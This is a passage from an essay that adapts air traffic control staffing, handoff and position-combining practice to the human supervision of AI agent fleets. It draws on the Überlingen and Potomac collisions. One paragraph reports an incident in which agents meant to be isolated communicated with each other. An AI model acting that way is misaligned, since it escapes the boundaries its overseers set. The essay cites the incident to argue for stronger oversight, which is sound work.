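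The average of 43 cars per person (3,000 cars divided by 70 people) is a poor guide to staffing because some of the cars are parked at any moment and the assistants respond to requests instead of supervising cars. With more than 400,000 trips a week, there are at least 34 trips for every hour that an assistant is on duty. Converting that into minutes of attention requires knowing how many requests a trip produces and how long each takes. Waymo collects these figures to plan its staffing but treats them as trade secrets. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often their staff intervene.

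Waymo's pool works because each question is short and needs little history, and because the car can pull over safely if nobody answers. Some questions from refund agents would also suit a pool, such as whether a photograph shows a damaged parcel. The decision about upgrading the refund database would not, because it depended on a failed backup, a rehearsal and an agreement with another area. The illustrative company could therefore pool its simplest refund questions and still give infrastructure a permanent executive.

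Pools can also run short of people. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. When they get too busy, it brings in more staff, transfers requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. An agent company could similarly pause part of its fleet.

### Do two people catch more errors?

If pairing costs a fourth salary, cross-checking has to justify part of that cost. Controllers value it, and some research on airline crews also supports it. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes a finding that captains whose crews made fewer errors stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. A co-pilot can question a plan only after hearing it. The finding is a correlation, though, and captains may talk more because a flight is going well.

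*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone and found the pairs no better at avoiding errors caused by trusting automation. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two. They flew a simple simulator, following a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. A computer aid told them when to act. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges were always accurate.

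The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

This falls well short of two independent checks. If two people each missed 1.85 of six events, or 31%, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, a drop from 1.85 to 0.6 would almost certainly have shown up. A drop smaller than about 0.7 events could have gone unnoticed, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

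The participants were students doing an artificial task, and experienced staff might do better. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the flight. This made them worse at checking, but it also made the test more realistic, because a planner for agents has a queue to screen and can't give full attention to the executive's decisions. Skitka's report mentions a parallel study in which two-person crews of professional pilots still made these errors, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

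A second person may lead the first to relax, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Simulator participants whose training explained how people over-rely on automated aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect. The training that worked did not help with events that the aid failed to announce, but the training is cheap enough that a company should still give it to every planner and executive.

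### Judging before talking

Two people help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses 20% of dangerous items, and call the correlation between their misses ρ. The share that both miss is:

Both miss = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

Suppose a planner and an executive each miss 20% of the items they should catch. The pair misses 4% if their misses are uncorrelated and 12% if the correlation is 0.5. If they always miss the same items, the pair misses 20% and the second person adds nothing. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the order of work matters. An executive who first reads "Recommendation: go ahead" already knows the planner's opinion and may look for reasons to agree, which would make the two more likely to miss the same items.

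The two should therefore judge important items separately before discussing them. Each reads the evidence and writes down a decision and the main reason for it before seeing what the other wrote. If their decisions differ, they discuss them. Neither outranks the other, so the company needs a rule for when they still disagree. The sensible rule is to delay the action, or to take the safer option if delay would do harm.

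The planner and the executive should also have independent evidence. In the simulator, both members of a crew got information from the same faulty aid. If the planner and the executive both read a summary by the same AI screener, they can both repeat its mistake. At least one of them should open the original log or check the database directly.

In the quickest version, the planner's recommendation stays in the escalation package, but the software hides it until the executive has entered a decision. This adds almost no time. A full second judgement takes as long as the first, so doing it for all three infrastructure decisions in the peak hour would take another 24 minutes, which the planner in Area 2 doesn't have. If the two people in Area 1 understood infrastructure, they could each make one of these eight-minute judgements and still have only 35 minutes of work. Unlike Area 2's planner,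 they would not have helped to shape the plan.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar requirement, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, and this one will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

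None of the illustrative company's fleets would fall under this rule. The ordinary planner and executive procedure would not satisfy it either, because the planner clears most items alone. The requirement that each person verify separately is still useful to other companies. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically recording each person's verification in the system's logs can be enough, and an agent company could keep the same kind of record.

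### Paired windows for the riskiest work

A company that cannot afford a pair all day could have one for part of it. Schwab proposes a daily two-hour window for software teams. Low-risk items still go through at other times, while high-consequence output waits for the two reviewers. They review the design of a change as well as its tests, and note unresolved risks, assumptions and the conditions for undoing the work.

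The two hours are Schwab's own judgement, and practice elsewhere varies widely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) reports that the remote staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks work 12-hour shifts with breaks. They answer occasional requests from trucks that can stop safely on their own, so their hours are weak evidence of how long someone can review code with full attention.

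The two-hour window suits separate judgement because both people are free to study the same item, but its capacity is small. At the working limit, each reviewer has 84 minutes for decisions, enough for ten infrastructure changes if both judge every one. An infrastructure fleet working at its peak rate for eight hours would escalate 24 changes, so the company would need to hold three windows a day or make fewer changes. It would also need an executive on duty outside the windows, because an agent restoring a failed service can't wait for the next one.

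## Setting boundaries between fleets and handing work across them

A planner and an executive can share responsibility for a supervision area only if everyone knows where it ends. Air traffic control draws these boundaries on a map. Agents' work isn't laid out geographically, so a company has to choose another basis for its boundaries, and some work will cross them wherever it draws them.

The FAA's *En Route Operations and Services* lists ten factors that determine a sector's size and shape, including traffic volume, types of aircraft and the amount of coordination needed. It also gives rules for drawing the boundaries, three of which apply well to agents.

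Boundaries should keep the longest possible stretches of each airway within one sector, so that flights change hands less often. Similarly, one supervision area should cover an agent workflow from start to finish. A refund involves reading the complaint, checking the order, working out the amount, sending the money and writing to the customer. If one area supervised messages and another supervised payments, every refund would cross a boundary. SKYbrary's *ATC Unit Coordination* puts a typical phone call between controllers at about 30 seconds, and both must be free for it. If all 30 items the illustrative refund fleet submits each hour needed such a call, each side would spend 15 minutes an hour on calls, more than a third of its working limit.

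The FAA also wants workload shared equitably among sectors. For agent fleets, this means balancing how much attention they need rather than how many agents they contain. It must also be possible to combine sectors later, which depends on the staff as well as the airspace. An American controller stays qualified on a group of related sectors, called an area of specialization. A company should likewise group fleets so that one person could qualify to supervise all the fleets in a group. Otherwise, it will need a specialist for each fleet even on a quiet night.

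These rules can conflict. In the example, code maintenance and infrastructure belong together by skill, because supervisors of either fleet must be able to read software. But one executive for both would have 48 minutes of decisions an hour, above the limit of 42. Putting infrastructure with refunds in Area 2 and leaving code maintenance alone in Area 1 keeps both executives within the limit, but Area 2's staff then have to learn two quite different jobs.

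### What a boundary should follow

| Boundary drawn by | What it keeps together | What it cuts through |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Work that needs the same knowledge | Systems that several tasks change |
| System changed | Every change to one database or server | Workflows that use several systems |
| Customer | Everything agents do for one customer | Systems that serve all customers |
| Level of risk | Dangerous steps, under the most experienced staff | Workflows with both safe and dangerous steps |

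Dividing fleets by task is probably the best default, because it keeps most workflows whole and lets supervisors specialise. Dividing them by customer suits a company that must keep its clients' data apart, such as an accounting firm, but each supervisor then has to understand every kind of work. Dividing them by risk is the weakest choice. An agent that drafts a refund and then pays it goes from low risk to high risk within a minute, and the person who takes over at the dangerous step has seen none of the earlier work. The sorting rule already sends risky items to the executive without moving them to another area.

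A company can combine these boundaries. The FAA allows high sectors to have different side boundaries from the low sectors beneath them. A company could similarly divide ordinary work by task but assign all changes to a production database to one area, whichever fleet they come from. When neighbouring facilities divide their sectors at different heights, the FAA requires a written agreement between them. Supervision areas whose boundaries don't line up also need a written agreement.

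### Who owns a shared database

*Common Format Letter of Agreement between ATS Units* (Cojocariu, 2019), EUROCONTROL's template for agreements between control units, defines an area of responsibility as airspace where a single unit provides the service. Supervision areas should follow the same principle, but it is harder to apply to a database. In the example, refund agents write records to the refund database, infrastructure agents upgrade it, and code agents change the program that reads it. Assigning the database to Area 2 doesn't settle whether a code agent may add a column.

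The boundary must therefore specify who decides on each kind of change. Here, Area 2 owns the database's records and structure, and Area 1 owns the program. Code agents may read records and propose changes to the structure, but only infrastructure agents may make those changes.

Cojocariu's template also describes an "area of common interest" on both sides of a border, where one unit's activities can affect the other's coordination. Controllers must know the airspace and restrictions just beyond their border, even though they don't control that airspace. The equivalent for agents is a short list of the databases, servers, budgets and quotas that two areas share, with an owner for each. Staff in both areas should know the list.

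Shared quotas are easy to forget when setting boundaries between fleets. SKYbrary's *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors* (2025) describes two controllers who each steer an aircraft close to their common border, so the aircraft come too close to each other even though neither crosses it. Similarly, two fleets can each stay within a shared limit but exceed it together. Suppose a payment provider accepts 100 requests a minute, and the refund agents and the code fleet's tests each send 60. The provider then starts to reject real refunds. The quota's owner should allocate a share to each fleet, and software should enforce it.

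### The written agreement

Control units use letters of agreement to set out how they will transfer flights. The FAA's *Letters of Agreement* tells managers to confine each letter to a single subject, sign it and review it at least once a year. European units usually write one long letter with annexes, according to SKYbrary's *Letters of Agreement between ATS Units*. The American format probably suits agents better, because a company can replace one short agreement without changing the others when a fleet's permissions change. An agreement between the two areas in the example might look like this.

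| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Changes to the structure of the refund database; Area 2 decides |
| Normal conditions of transfer | Area 1 asks at least two hours ahead, the change has worked on a test copy, and the code agent has released every file it had locked |
| Exceptions | The planners talk before any change that deletes data; during an outage, Area 2 may refuse all requests |
| Contacts | The planner on duty in each area, by phone if a message goes unanswered for ten minutes; the watch supervisor settles disagreements |
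| Authority to stop work | Anyone on duty in either area may pause the change or any release that depends on it; the area that owns the paused work decides when to resume |
| If the handoff software fails | Planners transfer work by phone until the watch supervisor restores normal procedure |
| Review | Every three months, and after any change of model or permissions |

Several of these parts come directly from aviation. In Cojocariu's template, supervisors decide at once to exchange flight details by voice if the data link fails, and they agree when to switch back. They can also agree to change the procedures for a set period. Aviation also has a precedent for authority to stop work. In its guidance, the FAA suggests that towers and airport managers agree in advance how staff will immediately halt operations on a runway when reports describe braking there as "nil".

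Control of an aircraft usually passes from one sector to the next where its path crosses the border between them, according to SKYbrary's *Transfer of Control* (2025). The FAA's *Sector Information Binders* requires each sector's reference binder to list any transfer points away from the border. Since an agent's task has no position, its transfer point has to be a condition that software can check, such as tests passed and no files locked.

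Well-chosen conditions can save both sides a conversation. In SKYbrary's example, controllers can transfer two successive flights at the same level silently, without agreeing each transfer, if the flights stay at least 10 nautical miles apart and diverge after the border. The controllers still send the estimated crossing times. The two areas could do the same with harmless changes, such as adding an empty column to a small table. As a safeguard in the FAA's own automated transfers, any deviation from the written procedure invalidates it for that flight, and the controllers have to talk. If the agent's change also includes renaming a column, the planners should have to talk too.

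A loose handoff agreement can be dangerous. In July 2019, controllers transferred a Boeing 737 bound for Malaga before it had entered the receiving sector. The flight then received unexpected headings that lengthened its route, and it came within 1.3 nautical miles of another descending 737 at the same level. SKYbrary reports that investigators blamed an overly permissive letter of agreement between Seville and Malaga.

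Cojocariu's template sets limits on such early control. For example, the receiving unit may be allowed to turn a flight by up to 45 degrees before the transfer, while the sending unit normally stays responsible for separating it from aircraft the receiver doesn't know about. If Area 2 may start work before a handoff is complete, the agreement should list the permitted steps, such as making a backup.

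### Handing a change from Fleet A to Fleet C

A flight keeps the same crew and instruments when it crosses a border, but a task often passes to a different agent that has no context from the earlier work. The human overseers therefore have to transfer that context as well as the responsibility. The procedure below is a proposal adapted from the FAA's rules in *Transfer of Radar Identification*.

In the example, a code agent has rewritten the refund form so that it records the currency of each payment. The form needs a new column in the live refund database, which only Fleet C may alter. Area 1 wants to release the form at 16:00.

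1. **Offer.** At 10:00, Area 1's planner asks Area 2's planner to have the column added at 14:00. Area 1 is still responsible for the request, and its agents stay out of the live database. Controllers likewise must normally complete a handoff before the flight enters the next sector.
2. **Context.** Controllers pass on information in a fixed order: the aircraft's position, its identity, its assigned altitude, and then anything the receiver can't see on the screen. Area 1's planner gives the name of the table, the number of the change, the exact alteration, and then what the written request leaves out. Here, the missing fact is that the old form, which stays in use until 16:00, will crash if the database requires it to fill in the new column.
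3. **Acceptance.** A receiving controller checks that the aircraft is where the sender says it is, and sets any restrictions before accepting. Area 2's planner compares the request with the live database and the schedule, and finds that the refund agents run a large batch at 14:00. SKYbrary advises controllers to offer an alternative when they reject a transfer, so the planner proposes 13:00, with the column allowed to stay blank. Area 1 agrees, and at 10:20 Area 2 accepts. Area 2 is now responsible for the database change, and Area 1 remains responsible for the form. Area 1 can't alter the request from now on without Area 2's approval.
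4. **Transfer of permissions.** The code agent has been working on a test copy of the database. Software removes its access to the copy before giving an infrastructure agent access for a rehearsal, so the two can't change it at the same time. The rehearsal succeeds. At 13:00 Area 2's executive releases the hold on the live database, and the infrastructure agent gets permission to alter that one table for 30 minutes.
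5. **Confirmation.** At 13:10 the executive looks at the live database and confirms that the column exists and the old form still works. Area 1's planner runs a test from the other side and acknowledges the result. The software then unlocks the 16:00 release. The two areas also agree that Area 1 will watch the new form until 18:00 and Area 2 will watch the database.

The executive in Area 2 could release the hold promptly because the planner had explained the change after accepting it. The FAA similarly requires a radar associate who accepts a handoff to make sure that the colleague at the radar position knows about it.

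### When each team thinks the other is watching

Suppose the two areas had not agreed who would watch the form. At 16:00 the new form goes live with a fault that records every payment in euros, even those in Swedish kronor. Area 1 assumes that Area 2 is watching, because Area 2 accepted the database change. Area 2 thinks its work ended at 13:10. Each area can point to a log entry that supports its view. Overnight, the refund agents send 500 euros to customers who should have received 500 kronor, roughly ten times too much.

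Controllers know this kind of misunderstanding well. SKYbrary describes coordination that leaves each controller with a different plan, and quiet sectors where a controller with no problems assumes that the neighbours have none either. Some signs can reveal the gap before it does harm:

- The log names nobody as responsible for a piece of work, or names two areas.
- One area has marked the work as handed over, but the other has never accepted it.
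- Nobody in either area has opened the work since the handoff.
- An alarm or an agent's question goes unanswered although both areas have people free.
- The two planners give different answers when someone asks them separately who is watching.

Software could continuously check all of these except the last, which takes a phone call. The call is usually worth making. SKYbrary advises controllers who suspect but aren't sure that somebody has already coordinated a flight to verify it, because coordinating twice is usually better than not coordinating at all.

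Both areas can also step in at once. SKYbrary describes two overloaded sectors that created a new conflict when each tried to solve an existing one without calling the other. SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation at Sector Boundaries* recommends that controllers coordinate corrective action, because the neighbour may have a different plan. If Area 1 restores the old form while Area 2 is converting the wrong currencies, the records could end up worse. Either area can pause the release alone, but they should agree on the repair.

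Aviation still has these problems despite long experience. EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2015) examined conflicts with adjacent sectors, which were then one of five top safety priorities, and EUROCONTROL's *Operational safety priorities* still lists them. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection with Adjacent Sectors*, the best protection seems to be a combination of four measures: software that predicts when aircraft will get too close, software support for coordination, a structured scan, and standard phrases and procedures. An agent company could check automatically for overlapping work, use handoff software, regularly review everything that has recently crossed a boundary, and agree on fixed wording for offers and acceptances.

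### Consulting another area without handing over control

When a flight will only clip the corner of a neighbouring sector, a full handoff may not be worth the effort, so controllers can use a point-out instead. The first controller shows the neighbour the aircraft and gets approval for it to enter, but keeps talking to the pilot.

Under the FAA's rules, the first controller must then follow the neighbour's restrictions, ask again before changing the aircraft's route, height or speed, and normally arrange any later handoffs. The neighbour must keep the visiting aircraft apart from the other flights in the sector. In en route control, the first controller can request approval through the computer, but if the neighbour takes no action, the request isn't approved and the two have to speak.

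For agents, a point-out would suit work that briefly affects another area without changing anything that area owns. Suppose a code agent in Area 1 needs to send the refund system harmless requests for ten minutes to test its speed. Area 2 approves the test for 15:00, after the refund batch has finished, and limits it to 20 requests a minute. It also makes sure no infrastructure agent restarts the server during the test. Area 1's executive keeps watching the code agent and can pause it. If the test needs another ten minutes, Area 1 asks Area 2 again.

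Busy teams may use point-outs for work that needs a handoff. SKYbrary describes a similar habit called sector skipping, in which controllers leave out a sector that a flight will cross very quickly. Over time they stretch the meaning of "quickly" until they skip a sector they should have included. A company should therefore set a firm limit on point-outs, such as a maximum of 15 minutes and no changes by the visiting agent, and require a handoff for anything beyond it.

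### Dependencies and faults that ignore boundaries

Controllers can see a border and usually know minutes ahead which flights will cross it, but software dependencies are much harder to see. A code agent could tidy up a date-formatting function, without touching anything outside Area 1, and break a report that the refund agents use every morning. Nobody would have offered a handoff, because no agent crossed a boundary.

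Aviation has a milder version of this problem. SKYbrary warns that a shortcut agreed between units A and B can take a flight close to unit C, so somebody has to call C as well. Controllers can find C on a map, but a software team may not know that anybody else uses its function. A company can identify some of the users from records of which programs read each database or call each function, but a month of records will miss a job that runs once a year. Changes to widely used components should therefore go to a small share of users first, with a tested way to reverse them.

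A bigger difference is that the three fleets may share a model, in which case a bad update can affect every area at once, however carefully the company has drawn the boundaries. If an update doubled the share of items that planners escalate in each fleet, the executives' combined load would rise from 60 to 120 minutes an hour. Two executives have only 84 minutes between them within the working limit, so neither could help the other. The company should therefore update one fleet first and wait before updating the rest, so that a fault appears in one area while the others still work normally.

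Written boundaries also depend on agents staying within them. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another in the July incident involving OpenAI's agents. Companies therefore need to enforce their boundaries with technical controls.

Permissions are the main way to keep fleets separate. Each fleet should have its own credentials, which work only on the systems it needs, and software should block messages and shared files between fleets except through the handoff system. If two fleets share a password, permissions no longer enforce the boundary between them. Permissions can't prevent every harmful effect, though. For example, the agent that broke the morning report had permission to edit the date function.

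A common log helps people find such effects. It should cover all areas, use one clock, and keep the same number for each piece of work through every handoff, and agents should not be able to edit it. Staff who see only their own area's log might notice a few more failures than usual and dismiss them. The watch supervisor could see from the common log that the failures in all three fleets began within minutes of the same update, though some harm may already have happened by then.

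The company therefore also needs a stop that covers every area. Anyone on duty should be able to trigger a general pause, in which agents start no new tasks and working agents follow their fleet's rules on when to pause. For an intrusion, or for agents that ignore the pause, a full stop should cancel every agent's credentials immediately, even partway through a change. The company should use it only when letting agents continue would be worse than interrupting them. After either kind of stop, the watch supervisor should restart one area at a time, because a fault in the shared model could otherwise return everywhere at once.

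## Splitting and combining roles as the load changes

The illustrative company needs both pairs only when it is busiest. At night the same fleets produce about a fifth as much work, a total of 25 minutes an hour for four people. The watch supervisor decides when to merge positions and when to reopen them. The supervisor can merge the planner's and executive's roles, which puts one person in charge of an area, or merge areas, which keeps the roles separate but gives each person more fleets to look after.

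### The FAA's rules on combining positions

American rules leave most of this decision to the supervisor on duty. Under the FAA's *Watch Supervision*, supervisors may consolidate positions after considering activity and the staff's qualifications, and the order sets no general traffic limit for doing so. It is stricter about local control, the tower position that clears aircraft to take off and land. Supervisors may add other kinds of work to that position only when traffic is significantly lower than usual, and may not add any while the tower is letting aircraft wait on a runway for takeoff clearance.

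The FAA also has rules about the supervisor's attention. It tells facilities to provide "standalone" supervision, in which the supervisor isn't also controlling traffic, as much as possible. A change to the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2026), which first took effect as a notice in August 2025, requires each facility to set procedures for standalone supervision and to tell a district manager whenever it can't be provided. Supervisors may still control traffic for limited periods, such as when little is happening. A supervisor who leaves the room or takes on a task that interferes with supervising must have a qualified replacement.

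The rules allow fewer staff at night. Facilities with both a tower and approach control must assign at least two fully certified people to the midnight shift, unless they have none available. One of the two may take over every function while the other has a meal or a break. A controller who works a watch alone also becomes the watch supervisor.

Between midnight and 5 a.m., a lone controller must positively acknowledge each flight that a neighbour hands over, by phone or with a keystroke. If the controller doesn't answer, the neighbour must find out at once what has happened. Facilities can suspend this procedure when traffic picks up. Buczek and Wiseman (2014), in *New Procedures to Improve Midnight Shift Alertness*, write that the FAA introduced it after several cases of controllers becoming unresponsive on night duty. It replaced separate "challenge check" phone calls. They add that it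 does not reduce the fatigue itself, which the FAA planned to address by changing shift patterns.

A company could use the same idea for a supervisor working alone. The three illustrative fleets submit about 12 items an hour at night, so requiring the supervisor to accept each one would show about every five minutes that the supervisor is awake. If an item waited too long, software would call the supervisor, then call a standby and pause the agents that can safely pause.

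### Why there are two thresholds

The proposal adds the load thresholds that the FAA's rule leaves out. The watch supervisor combines positions when the merged load will stay at or below 30 minutes per hour for the next two hours, and splits them before the load exceeds 40 minutes per hour. Both figures are illustrative and below the working limit of 42 minutes.

| What the supervisor merges | Merged load at peak (minutes per hour) | Combine at or below | Split before |
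|---|---|---|---|
| The two roles in Area 1 (code) | 48 | 63% of peak load | 83% |
| The two roles in Area 2 (refunds and infrastructure) | 75 | 40% | 53% |
| Everything, under one person | 123 | 24% | 33% |

The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching. With a single threshold of 35, a load that drifted between 34 and 36 could make the supervisor combine and split the same positions several times an hour. If each change needed a ten-minute briefing between two people, it would take 20 minutes of staff time to deal with a two-minute variation in load. With the gap, the load has to rise by a third before the supervisor reverses a decision to combine.

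The supervisor uses the two-hour forecast to avoid combining roles during brief lulls. If Area 2's load fell to 28 minutes at lunchtime but was forecast to recover by two o'clock, the supervisor would leave the pair in place.

### One day at the illustrative company

Suppose the load stays at a steady share of the peak during each part of the day.

| Hours | Load | People | Arrangement | Person-hours |
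|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00–10:00 | 50% | 2 | One person per area, with 24 and 37.5 minutes of work an hour | 8 |
| 10:00–18:00 | 100% | 4 | A planner and an executive in each area | 32 |
| 18:00–22:00 | 50% | 3 | One person in Area 1, a pair in Area 2 | 12 |
| 22:00–06:00 | 20% | 2 | One person active with about 25 minutes of work an hour, one on standby | 16 |
| **Total** | | | | **68** |

Keeping four people on duty all day would take 96 person-hours, so the varying schedule saves 29%.

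The morning and the evening have the same load but different staffing. In the morning, one person already holds both roles in Area 2, and 37.5 minutes of work is below the threshold for splitting them. In the evening, Area 2 starts with two people, and 37.5 minutes is too high to combine their roles. Merging the two areas under one planner and one executive wouldn't help, because with three minutes of coordination each, the planner would have 34.5 minutes of work and the executive 33, which are also above 30.

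Keeping the gap therefore requires a third person in the evening, which adds four person-hours a day. The company could reasonably raise its combining threshold for those hours if a few months of records showed that evening load always falls steadily, but the extra person is easy to justify if infrastructure trouble often starts after dinner.

The company may prefer to merge areas in the morning, when both arrangements meet the rule. A planner and an executive who covered all three fleets would share the work more evenly than one person per area would, and they could still check each other's work. But both would have to know every fleet.

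Real schedules save a little less. With eight-hour shifts, the company could have two people start at 22:00, two at 06:00, two at 10:00 and three at 14:00. That makes nine shifts, or 72 hours, and puts a fifth person on duty between 14:00 and 18:00 who can cover breaks. Breaks add hours to every version. If everyone took half an hour off after two hours of work, the 68 hours would become 85 and the 96 would become 120. None of these figures includes the watch supervisor.

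### The watch supervisor's procedure

At 17:30 the supervisor prepares for the evening.

1. Forecast the load for at least two hours. It should fall to half at 18:00 and stay there until 22:00. One person would then have 24 minutes of work an hour in Area 1.
2. Check qualifications, time on duty and the conditions that forbid combining. Both people in Area 1 can do both jobs, but the executive has been working for almost two hours and the planner for 40 minutes, so the planner stays.
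3. Choose between merging roles and merging areas. Here only the roles in Area 1 can merge within the rule.
4. Have the executive brief the planner while both still have their own screens.
5. Transfer the work at an agreed moment. At 18:00, software moves the executive's queue, alarms and stop controls to the planner's screen.
6. Confirm the change. The planner states which fleets and roles they now have, and the supervisor sends a test alarm to see that it reaches them.
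7. Record the time, the forecast, the reason and the names.

To split a position, the supervisor follows the same steps in reverse. This is harder because the person giving the briefing already has too much to do.

### Two emergencies on a quiet night

A low average load is a poor guide to the worst ten minutes of a shift. At 20% load, the illustrative fleets need about 2.4 decisions an hour, averaging five minutes each. If requests arrive independently, there is an 18% chance that another arrives while the person on duty is still working on one. That would happen three or four times a night, usually without harm, since most agents can wait.

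During an emergency that takes 40 minutes, the chance that at least one more decision arrives is about 80%, and about eight items also arrive for screening. The requests may not be independent. If all three fleets use the same model, one fault could cause problems in infrastructure and refunds at the same time, and one person would have to deal with both.

The person on duty also has nobody to check their work. The company can restore part of the cross-check by holding irreversible changes that could do great harm until morning, or by having the standby judge them separately. The infrastructure fleet would escalate only about five items a night, so this would not take the standby long.

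### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes who was in the control room.

Two controllers were on the night shift. At about 21:15 UTC, one went to rest in a lounge, under an arrangement between the controllers that management knew about and tolerated. The other then did the jobs of planner, executive and supervisor. An assistant stayed to help with routine tasks, but she wasn't qualified to control traffic. The lounge was out of earshot, so the controller would have had to phone for help.

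When the second controller left, neither of them knew that a delayed Airbus was also on its way to Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. The centre's computer had acknowledged a message about the flight at 21:11. Investigators assumed that it printed the paper strip for the controllers straight afterwards, but they couldn't establish when the remaining controller saw it. To talk to the Airbus, he had to use a different frequency at a second workstation, away from the one where he handled the Tupolev and the Boeing.

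Meanwhile, technicians had begun work on the centre's computers. The work disabled the visual alarm, designed to flag a conflict about two minutes ahead, and later cut the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. The controllers said they didn't know about the written instructions on the work, which did not list its effects on each workstation. Two extra staff were in the room to help, but nobody had told the controller what their tasks were.

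At 21:33:24 an alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe to the conflict. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through. An alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction to descend even after their onboard collision-avoidance system had told them to climb. The wider causes included incomplete and partly contradictory rules for using that system, and a management that did not keep all open workstations staffed at night and for years tolerated having only one controller working. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management.

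Combining the roles was therefore one of several causes. It had presumably gone well on many earlier nights, which may be why managers tolerated it. On this night the controller had also lost the alarm and the phone lines that could have made up for a missing colleague.

### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller in the tower was handling both local control and helicopter control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that the two positions had been combined since 15:40, about five hours before the collision, and had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day.

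Nobody could establish why an earlier supervisor had combined the positions. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log such changes, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to log the reason. The collision happened at 20:48, and the tower's rules normally required a separate helicopter position until 21:30 on weekdays. However, the supervisor could combine it earlier after considering the weather, staffing and traffic.

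The positions were combined even though three certified controllers were on break. The supervisor on duty told investigators that he had enough people to split the positions, but he regarded combining them as standard and recalled only "one helicopter at a time" in the last hour. Recorded data show five helicopters about 13 minutes before the collision.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the agency's chair, Homendy (2026) reports that the controller said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had ten aircraft. He thought about asking to split the combined positions but didn't, because a helicopter left the airspace. He would have asked if two more aircraft had arrived. The tower's procedures gave no guidance on when to ask for relief. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft.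 If the positions had been split, one would have had seven airplanes and the other five helicopters.

An assistant beside him was also assigned to watch for conflicts. When the alarm went off, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, which investigators said could have waited. The supervisor had been in his position for over two hours without the break that controllers are guaranteed, and investigators thought this had probably made him less alert. They recommended time limits for supervisors and a tool to help them assess risk.

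Some controllers liked the combined position because it spared them coordinating with a colleague, and one said it helped him build a bigger picture of the traffic. But helicopters and airplanes still used different frequencies, so their crews could hear the controller but not each other. The NTSB asked the FAA to study using one frequency when the positions are combined. A company that merges two supervision areas should likewise put both sets of alarms and requests into one view.

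Homendy reports a finding that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, and that combining them increased the controller's workload and hurt his performance. With a separate helicopter controller, the Army crew "might have received" an earlier and better warning. Combining the positions comes well down the agency's list of causes, which begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to act on warnings about the risk. The list also includes too much reliance on pilots to avoid each other by sight, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots.

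In both accidents, another qualified person was on duty but not at the position, so a roster would have shown enough staff on either night. The illustrative company's night plan, with one person active and one on standby, looks uncomfortably like the arrangement in Zurich. Being able to pause agents isn't enough, so the standby should also be awake, qualified on every fleet and able to take over within five minutes. They could spend the night on hands-on practice without agents, as long as they can stop immediately.

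### What a relief briefing should cover

A person taking over an area should first look at the screen for a few minutes, then hear the briefing, then say that they accept responsibility. Several items in the proposed checklist below cover facts that people lacked in Zurich or Washington.

| Tell the person taking over | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What is running, and each agent's next irreversible step | It shows what could need a decision first |
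| Open escalations, returned plans and unfinished handoffs | Their deadlines don't change with the shift |
| Work expected in the next two hours, including anything delayed | Neither controller in Zurich knew that the Airbus was coming |
| Alarms, phones and other tools that are off or unreliable | Zurich's controller had no visual alarm or direct phone lines |
| Recent changes to models, permissions or rules | Yesterday's habits may no longer be safe |
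| Paused agents, and when each may restart | They could otherwise all resume at once |
| Who else is on duty, what they do and how to reach them | Zurich's controller didn't know why the extra staff were there |
| The present load, and the load at which to ask for a split | Washington's tower had no guidance on when to ask |

The person leaving should stay for another ten minutes if the area is busy, because questions tend to come up only once somebody starts the work.

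Air traffic controllers commonly hear that mistakes cluster in the first minutes after a change of controller. This is plausible, since Bainbridge's plant operators also needed time to get a feel for the process. But a count of early errors can mislead. If errors were spread evenly over a 90-minute session, a sixth of them would fall in the first 15 minutes. Only a clearly larger share would suggest that the changeover causes errors, and even that could arise because supervisors bring in new people just as traffic is rising.

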